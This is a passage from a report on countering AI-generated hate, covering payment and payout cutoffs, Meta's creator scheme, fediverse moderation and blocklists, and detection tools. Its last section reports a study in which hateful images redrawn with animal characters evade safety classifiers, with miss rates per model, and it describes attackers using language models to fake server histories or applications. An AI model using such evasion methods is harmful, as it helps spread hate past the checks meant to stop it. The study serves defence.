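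Payment companies got two large model-sharing sites to change their rules within a few months. The effect on the supply of models was smaller, because archivists saved many of the deleted ones. It would be smaller still for hate, because these sites seem to have very few models made to generate it.

Many makers of synthetic hate never pay for a model or an image, because they use an app's free version or their own graphics card. Card companies could instead try to make hosted generators refuse hateful requests as a condition of accepting card payments. That would cover the tools used to make most of the synthetic hate that researchers have traced. Civitai's experience suggests that a small company would comply, but Google might not, because it has far more bargaining power and earns most of its money from other products.

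Payment may be more useful as a way to identify people than as something to withdraw. A free account takes a minute to replace, but if an AI company accepts only paying customers, a banned user needs another card as well as another email address to return. When xAI limited Grok's image editing to subscribers in January 2026, it gained payment details for everyone who used the feature. Requiring payment would also shut out people who can't afford a subscription and those with good reasons to stay anonymous.

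### What platforms pay people to post

*Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (Cinque, 2026) describes Facebook's payout scheme, the best-documented one. Meta created it in 2024 by combining several older schemes. People join by invitation, and Meta does not publish its criteria. It pays members for public videos, photos and written posts, and pays more when a post gets more engagement. Cinque separates three decisions that people often treat as one: whether a post may stay on Facebook, how widely Facebook recommends it, and whether its author earns anything. Meta can therefore stop paying for a post without deleting it.

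In 2025 Meta paid nearly $3 billion to 16 million accounts, an average of under $190 each for the year. The Pakistani operator of Islamophobic AI pages said he earned $1,500 a month from one page, nearly a hundred times the average rate.

Some of the money goes to committed extremists. *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook* (Landymore, 2026) recounts an August 2026 report by Australia's ABC News that Meta was paying accounts with neo-Nazi links. One belonged to a white nationalist activist whom Meta had been paying since September 2025. Another was the Facebook page of *The Noticer*, an Australian white-supremacist site that X had already banned for hateful conduct. The sums Meta paid are unknown. In October, *Meta Has Paid Far Right Accounts for Their Posts* (Pisoni, 2026) described similar findings in the United States, giving the example of a neo-Nazi cartoonist's strip mocking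 the suicide rate among transgender people. Pisoni's investigation identified at least 29 accounts with large audiences and a history of attacks on LGBTQ people, according to *Funding LGBTQ Hate* (Ellerton, 2026).

These investigations cover all kinds of hate, and most of the posts they describe may not involve AI. The accounts would probably exist without Meta's money. *The Noticer* promotes a cause and had a Facebook page before Meta paid it anything.

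People abroad who make anti-migrant AI content, by contrast, often post only for the payout. The Sri Lankan at the centre of one network ran an online "academy" with paid courses. ISD describes training videos in which he told students that political subjects go viral fastest, claimed that AI videos spread up to ten times faster than other posts, and showed how to find topics with ChatGPT. One page in his network had previously belonged to a Mexican church. A few of the pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration, which a committed anti-migrant campaigner would not do.

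The Pakistani operator had also paid other creators to teach him, and now teaches students for free. He told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that his English was too poor to follow his own videos, though he should have been able to understand much of their content from the pictures alone. *Meta's creator program pays Indonesian accounts* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes a woman in West Java who posts AI images and questions about Islam in groups devoted to the Australian politician Pauline Hanson and the late American activist Charlie Kirk. She said she didn't know who led Australia or the United States. Facebook recommended some of the groups to her, and creators in Indonesian chat groups swap tips on which ones pay best.

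Meta's monetization rules already cover much of this content. Posts that treat immigration, sexual orientation or gender identity in a "polarizing or inflammatory" way may earn less or nothing. ISD judged that Meta enforced the rule on immigration poorly.

### How a suspension changes the sums

*Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) gives the best picture of what happens when Meta stops paying someone. What To Fix, a nonprofit that studies platform payouts, worked with a Bosnian fact-checking organisation that was rating posts for Meta at the time. They took 290 Facebook pages that had each been fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025, and compared the dates of the ratings with an archive of the pages Meta was paying. Of these pages, 51 had been in a payout scheme at some point, and one collected 30 "false" ratings before Meta paused its payments. Of the pages that lost their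 payouts, 84% got them back. More than half of the suspensions ended within a month, and some lasted two days.

The study covers false posts, not hateful ones, and Meta may treat hate more strictly. It also relies on one fact-checker in one small market. Even so, a simple calculation shows that a short suspension would do little to deter anyone who posts for money.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator posts one video a day. A hateful video earns him $10 and a harmless one $6, because anger attracts more viewers. If the platform's only response is to withhold payment for the hateful videos it catches, he earns more from hate until it catches 40% of them, which brings his average down to $6.

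Now suppose that each time the platform catches one, it also suspends all his payouts for *s* days. If it catches a share *q* of the hateful videos, he earns on average:

daily income = 10 × (1 − q) ÷ (1 + s × q)

This equals $6 when q = 4 ÷ (10 + 6s). The table shows the result for suspensions of different lengths.

| Suspension after each catch | Share the platform has to catch |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
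| 2 days | 18% |
| 90 days | 0.7%, or about one video in 140 |

A long suspension can make posting hate unprofitable even if the detector misses nearly all hateful videos. That is a large advantage over deletion, where every missed video reaches its audience. But the suspension has to apply to the person. If the operator has a second page in the scheme, he can post there while the first is suspended, and the share of hateful videos the platform needs to catch rises back towards 40%. What To Fix found that Meta sometimes suspended a page from one payout scheme while it remained eligible for others. It recommends that Meta suspend everything a person controls, including new pages and new bank details, for minimum periods that lengthen with each offence.

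On 3 March 2026, during the war with Iran, X announced a 90-day suspension of payments for anyone who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying that they were AI-generated. A second offence would end the payments permanently. The rule covered only people in X's payout scheme and only that kind of video (Engadget, *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*, 2026), and anyone could still share the videos unpaid (404 Media, *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage*, 2026). It did not address hate, so an antisemitic AI video about the war would have complied if it had a label.

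X closed that scheme in September 2026. Its replacement pays for original posts and has stricter rules on AI and conflict, according to Pavithran in *New rules revealed*. American creators can now collect their earnings only through X's own payment service, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X Money will be the only payout option for U.S. creators*. An outside payment company that objected to one of those creators would have less chance to intervene, because X now both decides who earns and delivers the money.

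In December 2026, YouTube stopped paying for any AI-generated music, according to *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026). The rule doesn't require anyone to recognise hate. The creator of an AI-generated song celebrating the deaths of Jews would earn nothing from it on YouTube, and neither would the creator of an AI-generated lullaby. The rule is easy to apply evenly, but it wouldn't deter anyone motivated by hatred.

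### Is this the strongest lever on people who post for income?

Cutting off the money probably works. Meta chose to pay these accounts, can see what they post and can stop paying them at any time. A person wrongly cut off loses income but can still speak. Displacement also helps, because an operator who switches to football or cat videos has stopped making hate. The Pakistani operator deleted many of his posts and promised to avoid the subject after a British Muslim reporter confronted him about the harm.

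But no one has tested what happens to a network like the Sri Lankan one after its payouts end, and these operators have other sources of income. An ABC investigation looked at 370 images that 14 foreign-run accounts posted in a week, many of them AI-made pictures of Australian politicians. Most of the accounts seemed to be after money. *The Repost #10* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, notes that they most commonly earned it by linking to fake news websites, and less often through Meta's payment scheme. Meta could make those links less visible, but that would restrict distribution rather than payment.

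Others use hate to collect an audience they can sell to later. *The data makes it undeniable*, a JNS opinion piece, describes 12 AI-generated "rabbis" on Instagram who repeated myths about Jewish control of money and had a combined 2.1 million followers. Researchers traced the accounts to scammers in South India. Ending payouts would not affect that business either, though deleting the accounts would.

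Platforms also have a reason to hesitate before cutting off the money. Meta pays for engagement because engagement sells advertising, and a video that makes people angry may increase both. Ellerton reports that What To Fix has sued Meta, arguing that the company fails in its duty to reduce risks under the Digital Services Act by paying accounts that spread disinformation or are under EU sanctions.

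Cutting off the money helps a fediverse server's moderators only indirectly. If fewer people make hateful clips for Facebook, the server's members have fewer to copy from there.

### When payment companies judge lawful speech

In July 2025 two online games stores, Steam and itch.io, removed or hid large numbers of adult games. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had asked payment companies to stop serving both stores because they sold games depicting rape and incest. Steam's owner, Valve, banned content that might breach its payment processors' standards. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many that no one had complained about.

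Mastercard then said that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard had not contacted it directly, but that the processors and banks in between had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage Mastercard's brand. A developer whose game had disappeared could not tell which company had made the decision, and so had nobody to appeal to.

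The same thing has happened in Japan. Fantia, a site where fans support amateur artists, lost Visa and Mastercard payments after four other Japanese sites that host adult material had lost them, according to Automaton's *Another Japanese content creators' platform loses Visa/Mastercard support*. Artists in Fantia's all-ages section lost their card-paying supporters too. Tusikov (2021), in *Censoring Sex*, calls the pattern "digital redlining", after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, and argues that it hurts small businesses and people working alone most.

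Rules against hate can go wrong in the same way. In 2018 PayPal suspended the accounts of anti-fascist organisations and individuals under the policy it had used against the far right. According to a critical essay for the US Social Science Research Council, PayPal cited no specific incident, only "intolerance that is discriminatory". Corynne McSherry, the EFF's legal director, told Fox News that payment companies are "largely unaccountable" because they write their own contracts and can remove a customer without explanation.

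There are only a handful of card networks, so a person who loses Visa and Mastercard loses access to most of the online economy. Losing Facebook payouts is less severe, because that person can still take a job, sell a book or accept donations. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of the payment companies, that the law gives a business wide freedom to choose its customers and that a hate group is free to find another processor.

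Cutting off payouts also raises the problem of appeals, though in a milder form. Ellerton reports that Facebook restricted the reach of a gay Bavarian-dance club in Berlin without saying which post had broken its rules. When the club complained to the German regulator, officials said the case could take up to ten months. A creator who lived on payouts would go without that income while a similar complaint was pending. Mistaken penalties often fall on posts from the groups that hate rules are meant to protect.

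### What American officials may not do

In the United States a payment company may choose to drop a hateful customer, but officials may not force it to. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a classified-advertising site with many adult listings. Both stopped within days. A federal appeals court held in *Backpage v. Dart* that the sheriff had violated the First Amendment, because he had used threats of official action to cut off payments to a publisher he couldn't lawfully shut down.

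The Supreme Court applied the same principle unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo was New York's chief regulator of banks and insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she urged the companies she regulated to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association, the country's main gun-rights group. The NRA said she had also privately offered to overlook one insurer's violations if it stopped working with gun groups. The Court held that, if the NRA's account was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but they may not threaten those companies to punish the group's views. In July 2025, however, an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the suit because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

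A governor can therefore call on PayPal to stop serving a neo-Nazi shop, but can't hint that refusing will lead to an investigation. The handshake agreements that Tusikov documented against counterfeiters would be much riskier for officials to arrange against lawful hate.

Since August 2025 the federal government has pushed in the opposite direction. President Trump's executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* targets "politicized or unlawful debanking", in which a financial company restricts a customer's services because of the customer's political or religious beliefs, or because it dislikes the customer's lawful business for political reasons. The order told banking regulators to stop using "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, when they supervise banks, and to look for companies that had debanked people and penalise them where the law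 allows.

An executive order instructs federal agencies. It gives a hate group no new right to sue, and another president could withdraw it. It may still make a cautious bank or payment company hesitate to drop such a group, because much hateful speech is lawful and political, and a company that drops an anti-Muslim campaign may have to persuade a regulator that it objected to threats rather than opinions. The order probably doesn't cover Facebook's payouts, because Meta is buying posts from creators rather than providing them with bank accounts.

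## How do communities on federated networks keep synthetic hate out?

A volunteer who moderates a Mastodon server can decide what reaches its members, but she can't delete a picture from the whole network or cut off anyone's income. She can keep a hateful picture off her server without knowing whether an AI model or a person made it.

### A moderator's tools

Suppose a member reports an AI-made picture of Muslims as snakes. If another member posted it, the moderator can delete it, and her server then sends a deletion notice to the servers that hold copies. She can also act against the account. Mastodon's documentation lists four measures:

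1. Marking the account as sensitive puts every picture it posts behind a warning.
2. Freezing it stops the user from posting or doing anything else with it, but leaves the old posts up.
3. Limiting it, formerly called silencing, hides its posts from everyone on the server who doesn't already follow it, though people can still find it by searching.
4. Suspending it removes the account and all its posts from public view. The server keeps the data for 30 days in case the moderator changes her mind, then erases them.

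The user gets an email about the decision and has 20 days to appeal. Moderators prefer different measures. According to Hachyderm's *Moderation Actions and Appeals Process*, moderators at this Mastodon server seldom delete posts or limit accounts, because they want users to show that they can put things right themselves.

If the author's account is on another server, the moderator can remove only her own server's copy. She can limit or suspend the account as her members see it, but she can't freeze it, and moderators elsewhere make their own decisions. People targeted by a picture may therefore have to report it to one server after another, each with its own rules, as Kalidindi (2025) points out in *Moderating Cross-Platform and Cross-Instance Abuse on Decentralized Networks*.

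When the trouble comes from a whole server, the moderator can act against all its accounts at once, including any opened later.

| Measure against a server | What her members still receive from it |
|---|---|
| Reject media | Text only, without pictures, videos, profile images or custom emoji |
| Limit | Posts by people they already follow; other accounts stay out of sight unless someone looks for them |
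| Suspend (defederation) | Nothing |

Rejecting another server's media works well when its members post many AI-made caricatures but also hold conversations that the administrator's own members value. This also removes their ordinary photographs, and it does nothing about hateful text.

Suspension does the most damage to harmless users. It deletes every follow between the two servers, and Mastodon doesn't restore them if the moderator later lifts the block. Unless the operator changes a setting, people on the blocked server can also still read public posts on hers. A raiding group could still take a member's photograph and have an AI tool turn it into something humiliating, though they would have to post the result somewhere else.

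Members can also protect themselves by blocking an account or an entire server, which doesn't affect anyone else on their own server (Hachyderm, 2024).

### Who keeps the shared blocklists

No volunteer can inspect every server in the fediverse, so moderators warn one another. Many watch the hashtag #FediBlock, which the artist Marcia X created so that people could report servers where they had encountered abuse. Others import a blocklist, a file that lists servers to block. Mastodon displays the entries, the moderator unticks any she disagrees with, and Mastodon blocks the rest.

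In a 2025 survey covering 184 fediverse servers and similar services, 58% of those who answered used such lists, up from 50% a year earlier (IFTAS, *2025 Social Web Trust & Safety Needs Assessment Report*, 2026). IFTAS (Independent Federated Trust and Safety) is a small American nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators.

IFTAS maintains several lists itself. Rohan Kumar, who writes as Seirdy, keeps two more. Zhang and colleagues compared five of the most widely used.

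| List | How a server gets on it |
|---|---|
| FediNuke (Seirdy) | Kumar judges it among the worst and has evidence |
| Tier-0 (Seirdy) | At least 15 of 27 source lists include it, subject to Kumar's corrections |
| Garden Fence | Several chosen servers have blocked it |
| CARIAD (IFTAS) | At least 51% of a group of large servers have blocked it |
| Do Not Interact (IFTAS) | IFTAS staff have reviewed it and recommend blocking |

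These blocklists are short. The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* (2023), an essay since updated, lists about 140 servers for FediNuke, 380 for Tier-0 and 136 for Garden Fence, which requires six of its seven sources to agree. The administrator of one server on FediNuke boasts on the server's information page that racial slurs and cyberbullying are common there.

Moderators block for many reasons besides hate. Zhang and colleagues found that 364 of 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons. Among the 169, 69.8% mentioned spam, 37.9% hate speech, 21.9% transphobia and 17.8% racism.

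### Gab

The best-known test of these tools came before generative AI and involved Gab, a far-right social network. Google removed Gab's app for hate speech, according to Free Speech Project's *Google blocks social-media app Gab from Play Store, citing hate speech*, and Apple rejected the app because Gab did too little to moderate its users' posts.

In May 2019 Gab's managers announced a way around Apple and Google. They would abandon their own software and copy Mastodon's, which is free for anyone to use. Gab's users could then log in through any of the dozens of Mastodon apps already in the two companies' app stores, "whether Apple and Google like it or not", in the words of the announcement reproduced in *Gab Will Become a Mastodon Fork* (2019). Gab completed the move on 4 July.

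Mastodon's developers couldn't stop Gab from switching to their code. Eugen Rochko, who founded the project, explained that its licence lets anyone use the code provided that they publish their changes (Rochko (2019), in *Gab switches to Mastodon's code*). He let each server decide whether to block Gab. Techdirt's *Content moderation case study decentralized social media platform Mastodon deals with influx* (2021) reports that he did so because a ban across the whole network would be almost impossible.

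Rochko told The Verge that every administrator he dealt with had already blocked Gab, including those of mastodon.social, the flagship server, and that Gab was essentially isolated. Some administrators went further and blocked any server that failed to block Gab. F-Droid's *Recent events on the forum* reports that the volunteers behind F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, found their own account on such a server. Not all of them liked its policy, but they stayed.

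App makers also had to decide whether to block Gab. The developers of Tusky and Toot! stopped Gab's users from logging in, according to Mastodon (2019). By mid-July, four of six Mastodon apps had blocked Gab, according to a count by The Verge quoted in Techdirt's *Gab, Mastodon And The Challenges Of Content Moderation On A More Distributed* (2019). The developer of another app, Fedilab, declined to build in a permanent block, arguing that server administrators and users already had the tools they needed.

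Blocks by other servers cut Gab's users off from most of the people they could have reached in the fediverse. In *Labour pains*, Spencer-Smith and Tomaz (2025) say the major servers isolated Gab, and cite another scholar who calls this a success for decentralised moderation. Nobody seems to have counted how many Gab posts reached other servers before and after the blocks, so the evidence that they isolated Gab comes mainly from administrators who opposed the site.

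Gab's users could still post to one another on its website, and its managers kept the software, domain name, hosting and payments. The managers had wanted Mastodon mainly for its apps, which server administrators did not control. Only the app makers could block Gab in the apps, and because some refused, Gab users could switch to an app that allowed it.

Gab was also an unusually easy target because it was famous, used a single domain name and announced its arrival seven weeks ahead. A raiding group of 50 people on a newly registered domain gives no such warning.

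### What happens after a block

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, measured how defederation affects users on both sides. They collected about 104 million public posts from Mastodon and Pleroma servers in 2021 and 2022 and checked daily which servers had added others to their public blocklists. They then looked for accounts that had previously replied to someone on the other side of a new block and had therefore lost a connection.

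After exclusions, the study had 258 such accounts on blocked servers and 150 on blocking servers, from 214 blocks. It matched each account with one that no block had affected, based on how much they posted, how many replies they sent and the size of their server. It then compared the 91 days before each block with the 91 days after, using the same difference-in-differences method as the Parler study.

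A typical account on a blocked server wrote 18.5 posts in the week before the block and 13 in the week after. Its matched counterpart wrote 20.5 in both weeks. Colglazier and colleagues estimate that being blocked reduced posting by about a fifth, though the data are consistent with a reduction of 11% to 31%.

Accounts on the blocking servers posted less afterwards, but so did their counterparts, and the model showed no clear effect. With only 150 accounts, though, the data are consistent with anything from a 22% fall to a 7% rise, so the study can't rule out that blocking reduces a server's activity.

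The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. They detected no change on either side. If people on the blocked servers wrote a fifth fewer posts, and those posts were on average as toxic as before, they wrote roughly a fifth fewer toxic posts. Some may have made up the difference from new accounts elsewhere, which the study would have missed because it followed accounts rather than people.

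Two design choices limit what the study can show about synthetic hate. Perspective scores only text, so a caricature with a cheerful caption would count as harmless. To keep the comparison clean, the study also excluded accounts that lost connections on several different days. That probably removed many users of the most notorious servers, because administrators tend to block such a server on different days, as they did with Gab.

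Colglazier and colleagues also did not measure exposure, which is what moderators mainly want to reduce. Exposure falls almost to zero for members of the blocking server, because their server no longer accepts the blocked server's posts. Nobody has measured whether the blocked users come back under another name.

Arregui-García and colleagues instead studied the whole network, using 5,413 Mastodon servers for which they had both the follows between servers and a daily record of blocks from August 2023 to July 2024. About 932 servers issued blocks and 4,848 received at least one, so at least 367 both issued and received them. New servers kept appearing in both groups, but 98.6% of server pairs kept the same relationship from one day to the next.

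They then simulated how a piece of information would spread, dividing the servers into those that issued blocks and those that only received them. A server could pick up the information from any server it was connected to in its own group, but it could pick it up from the other group only after a certain share of its connections had it. Information that started among the blocking servers reached about 96% of that group and spread fairly well to the other. Information that started among the other servers had much more trouble reaching the blocking servers, especially when the required share was high.

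The researchers conclude that thousands of uncoordinated decisions can contain servers that break common norms. That may be right, but their simulation is weak support. It assumed that information crosses between groups less easily, and it used a fixed map of follows instead of tracking real posts. When the researchers turned every block into an open connection, more information spread, but it still did not cross easily between groups. Much of the separation comes from people not following each other.

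Nearly 90% of the servers in the study had received at least one block, and most of those can't have been devoted to hate. A moderator can learn very little about a server from one block, which is why the shared lists are based on agreement about which servers to block.

### Mistakes that spread

In *Fediverse Blocklists*, Gehl (2025) studies how the people who make fediverse blocklists try to cope with three problems that arise with any list. A list doesn't include the criteria its maker used, an entry is either on it or off it, and it can keep growing. FediNuke's entries come with links or screenshots showing what happened, which moderators call receipts, while Do Not Interact comes without an explanation of how IFTAS reached its decisions. Even Garden Fence, whose makers document their methods, relies partly on blocklists that aren't public.

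A shared blocklist can pass on a judgement that nobody who uses it would make. An early list by a maintainer known as Oliphant drew on a server with a single user, who had blocked many other servers because posts about sex and romance made that user uncomfortable. That was a reasonable choice for one person, but Oliphant's longest list included every server that any source had blocked, so it spread that choice to other communities. The administrator of pettingzoo.co, a server on that list, objected that it hurt queer communities that are open about sex.

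On Twitter, a widely copied blocklist promoted by the actor Wil Wheaton included many transgender and Black people, some because they had made a Star Trek joke. According to a 2018 thread quoted by The Nexus of Privacy, independent artists lost most of their income when their customers could no longer see them, and one had still not recovered years later.

Lists can also fail marginalised people by leaving servers out. IFTAS itself warned that CARIAD does not protect LGBTQ people or ethnic minorities, because it reflects what large servers have chosen to block. A moderator who spoke to Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the people who run those servers, mostly "cis, white guys". In the title of a 2025 paper, Melder, Lerner and DeVito describe the conflict as one between "Community Protection and Mutual Aid".

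Yet the people most exposed to abuse often defend blocklists most strongly. "If these blocklists didn't exist, my server wouldn't have lasted a month", a Black administrator wrote in a post that The Nexus of Privacy reproduces. She supported a better process for removing servers from the lists, but not if it meant more racist abuse.

Moderators differ on how readily to block other communities. Of the twelve people Zhang and colleagues interviewed, some blocked first and invited complaints, because a mistaken block cuts off contact temporarily while a missed one can lead to harassment. Others refused to apply someone else's moral judgement to a whole community and checked every blocklist entry by hand. One who valued openness still advised starting too strict and relaxing later, because "burnout is real".

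The proposed remedies mostly aim to add the information that a bare blocklist leaves out. Zhang and colleagues built a trial tool that let moderators choose a severity for each server and filter blocks by reason, for example accepting those for racism and skipping those for sexual content. Moderators who tried it liked the filters and asked for additions, including dates, the source of each block and a way for a team to vote. The Nexus of Privacy recommends appeals, reviews by people from the groups that lists tend to harm, and warnings before an automatic update cuts anyone's connections. The developer Emelia Smith has built FIRES, a system that publishes this kind of data as recommendations other servers can subscribe to.

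All of these practices have drawbacks. Receipts can expose a maintainer to a libel claim or may show only part of a long dispute, and checking hundreds of them takes days. Appeals also have limits. IFTAS handles most requests to leave CARIAD within three business days, but requests must be in English, and a server stays on the list as long as enough of the source servers still block it.

### The people who do the work

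IFTAS's survey counted 290 moderators across the 184 services, or about one for every 3,500 active accounts, compared with one for every 1,200 a year earlier. IFTAS cautions that a different mix of servers may partly explain the change. Only 16.8% of the services have a moderator available around the clock, so there will often be no moderator available during a raid at three in the morning.

Most of this work is unpaid, and only 8% of the services pay moderators anything, usually out of leftover donations. The services that shared their finances raised a combined $13,933 a month and spent $21,402 on fixed costs. One moderator in five reported trauma or burnout, the same share as in 2023. Kissane and Kazemi found that fediverse servers often collapse from overwork and lack of money, so members can lose their community even without an attack.

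Small size has advantages too. Kissane and Kazemi are optimistic about medium-sized servers because their moderators know the local culture, which a global platform's staff usually don't. For example, a moderator on a Jewish server would understand the squirrel video without an explanation.

She does need help with everything else, and IFTAS has had less and less help to offer. In March 2025 it shut down most of its services for lack of funding, according to Fediverse Report. These included a scanner for child sexual abuse images and FediCheck, a program that kept a server's blocks matched to IFTAS's lists. Four of the twelve moderators Zhang and colleagues interviewed had mentioned using FediCheck.

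IFTAS (2025) then announced it was closing its online community for moderators, where several hundred people had signed up but few took part. By January 2026 one person was running the organisation full time without pay. That July IFTAS replaced the website behind CARIAD with plain files and told users that the old service was already broken (IFTAS, *Deprecation Notice CARIAD Domain Observatory Transition*, 2026). Moderators can now choose among versions that require 51%, 66% or 80% agreement, or take one combined file.

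The blocklists are still available, and some server software can subscribe to them automatically. But much of the decentralised network's protection depends on one unpaid worker and a few hobbyists. If they stopped, servers would keep their existing blocks but learn about new threats more slowly.

### Labels on Bluesky, filters on Nostr

A Mastodon moderator decides what to restrict for everyone on her server. Bluesky applies its own default moderation but leaves more of the choice to individual users, who can subscribe to a labelling service and set the app to hide the posts and accounts it tags, put them behind a warning or show them as usual.

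Labels avoid the worst fault of defederation because labelling one hateful account does not affect harmless users on the same server. A label on a Bluesky user's permanent identifier also remains when the user moves to another host, whereas a banned Mastodon user can start afresh by opening an account on another server.

But a label protects only the people who subscribe to the service that applied it. A new Bluesky user targeted by a raid has probably never heard of the service that would have helped. Labelling services also need people to apply the labels. IFTAS ran one for Bluesky but closed it too in the cuts of March 2025 (IFTAS (2025)).

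Bluesky users can subscribe to shared lists of accounts to block. The Nexus of Privacy warns that, as on Mastodon, these lists risk quietly cutting off people who have done nothing wrong.

Nostr leaves nearly all moderation to relay operators and readers. An operator can refuse posts signed with a particular key, though only on that relay. Readers can mute a key, or use an app that shows only posts by people they follow and the people those people follow. Some relays charge a fee, or make the sender's computer do a calculation before each post that barely delays a single message but greatly slows anyone sending a million.

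Creating a new Nostr key is free and instant, so muting a persistent attacker achieves little. Showing only posts from a circle of acquaintances works far better because a new key is in nobody's circle, but this also hides newcomers who know no one on the network.

### What cheap synthetic hate changes

The volume of hateful pictures matters less when they all come from one server, because blocking that server takes a minute whether its users have sent ten pictures or ten thousand. The blocks against Gab would have kept out its members' pictures even if they had had today's image generators.

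Volume matters a great deal when it comes from many servers. Suppose one man opens 50 accounts on 50 well-run servers and uses an AI model to give each a plausible history before posting hateful caricatures from all of them. Moderators can't block 50 good servers to stop him, so those on every server have to deal with each account as it appears, while he replaces the ones that are removed. Software that compares images or classifies text might save them some of this work.

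Federated networks have already faced a similar campaign, though its subject was politics and not hate. In October 2025, pro-Russian propagandists created hundreds of accounts across Mastodon-type servers and Bluesky, fed by automated streams of posts. IFTAS's *The 2026 Social Web Operations Survey is Open* (2026) says that automated spam and coordinated disinformation now take up more of operators' time each day than user reports.

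Many servers approve new members by hand, and some ask applicants to write a few words about themselves, but a language model can write those. Invitation-only servers are better protected because an attacker has to deceive an existing member.

Attackers could also use disposable accounts to turn the blocklists against the people who use them. To isolate a small queer server, someone could register there, post AI-made hate and then report the server to the #FediBlock hashtag. A moderator interviewed by Zhang and colleagues feared a low-tech version, in which right-wing users mass-report innocent accounts, as they have on commercial platforms. No case with synthetic content has come to light, but the attack would take very little effort, and receipts would make the problem worse because the screenshots would show real posts from the server.

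New servers pose a different problem because of how blocklists reach agreement. A list like Garden Fence names a server once six of its seven sources have blocked it. As an invented example, suppose each source independently has a 50% chance each week of noticing a new hateful server.

| Time since the server opened | Chance that a given source has blocked it | Chance that it is on the shared list |
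|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50% | 6% |
| 2 weeks | 75% | 44% |
| 3 weeks | 87.5% | 79% |
| 4 weeks | 94% | 93% |

An operator who abandons each domain name after a week and buys another for a few dollars would almost always stay off this list. If one source were enough to list a server, his would be listed within a week 99% of the time, but the list would also include every source's mistakes. If each source had a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a particular harmless server, that server would have a 30% chance of being listed, compared with almost none when six sources must agree. Real administrators copy one another, so good decisions and mistakes both spread faster than in the example.

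People who run hate servers have always been able to move to a new server every week. This used to be a nuisance because they had to bring people and posts with them or the new server would look empty. AI models can now fill a server with fake members, profile pictures and months of backdated small talk in an afternoon, so another server's administrator who checks its public page may see nothing wrong.

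IFTAS expects moderators to respond by adopting what it calls consent-based federation. Today, a server exchanges posts with every other server until someone blocks it. Under consent-based federation, a new server would stay disconnected until a moderator approved it, perhaps on the recommendation of communities the moderator trusts. That would close the gap in the table, because a day-old server could not send its pictures to communities that had not approved it.

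If servers connected only to those they had approved, five friends starting a server about birds would have to ask the people running thousands of others to let them in. Those people are volunteers with too little time already, and many would probably approve only servers they had heard of, which would push newcomers towards the few largest ones.

The Nexus of Privacy suggests a milder approach: accept every new server but limit it at first. Anyone could follow accounts on a new server and read their posts from the first day, but notifications from those accounts would go to a separate folder instead of straight to the people they mention. Targets would then mostly not see a raid launched from a new domain, though raids from accounts on established servers would still get through.

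## Can detection tools, shared fingerprints and AI labels help small communities?

A moderator who can't block fifty good servers has to sort the pictures they send, and software can help her in three ways. A classifier is an AI model that estimates whether a picture or post is hateful. A fingerprint, or hash, lets her check a file against files that other people have already judged. A provenance label attached to a file, or a watermark hidden in it, records which tool made the file.

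To flag the squirrel video, a classifier has to recognize that the squirrel stands for Jews and that the theft repeats an old slander. Once someone has listed the clip, a fingerprint will match it without anyone having to interpret it again. A label can show that an AI generator made the clip, but the same label would appear on a harmless AI-generated squirrel video.

A picture isn't hateful just because it is AI-made. Most AI pictures attack nobody, and a caricature drawn by hand can be just as hateful as a generated one. A caption can also change what a harmless picture means. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* gives the example of an ordinary generated street scene posted with the words "I know your address".

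### How much the detectors miss

Chu and colleagues got image generators to draw hateful scenes with animal characters, then tested whether software would recognise the images as hateful. They gave five detectors 4,370 images that human reviewers had labelled hateful. Three of the detectors were general AI models that can process images. The other two were LlavaGuard, an open model built for safety checks, and Q16, an older and simpler classifier.

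| Detector | 30 original pictures of people | Those pictures redrawn with characters | All 4,370 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 76.6% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 97% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 80% | 65.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 70% | 37.5% | 28.0% |

The first column is imprecise because it covers only thirty pictures, but every detector did worse once characters had replaced the people. About 450 images (10.4%) got past all five detectors. A server that ran all five and acted on any alarm would still miss those images, and it would also act on every detector's false alarms.

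Part of the reason may be that the detectors rely on human faces. Q16 gave an anti-Asian caricature a hate score of 0.734. When a cat replaced the person in the same scene, the score fell to 0.342, and the face contributed much less to it. Chu and colleagues picked such pairs to illustrate the problem, so these examples can't explain every miss.

Two ready-made moderation services, from OpenAI and Amazon, flagged none of the 30 original pictures, which still showed the targets as people. When OpenAI extended its service to images in 2024, the image checks covered sexual and violent content but not hate. A volunteer who connected her server to the service could easily think she was protected from hateful images.

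### Two fixes, and the next code

Chu and colleagues then tried to fix the detectors. In their first successful method, an AI model describes the picture, including clothing, props and any text, without dwelling on the characters' species. The model then rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, and finally judges whether the rewritten scene is hateful. A still from the squirrel video might become "a man in religious Jewish dress carries a bag of money out of a bank". In a new test, the method caught 92.7% of the hateful pictures, compared with 69.2% without the rewriting step, and wrongly flagged three of 3,650 harmless ones.

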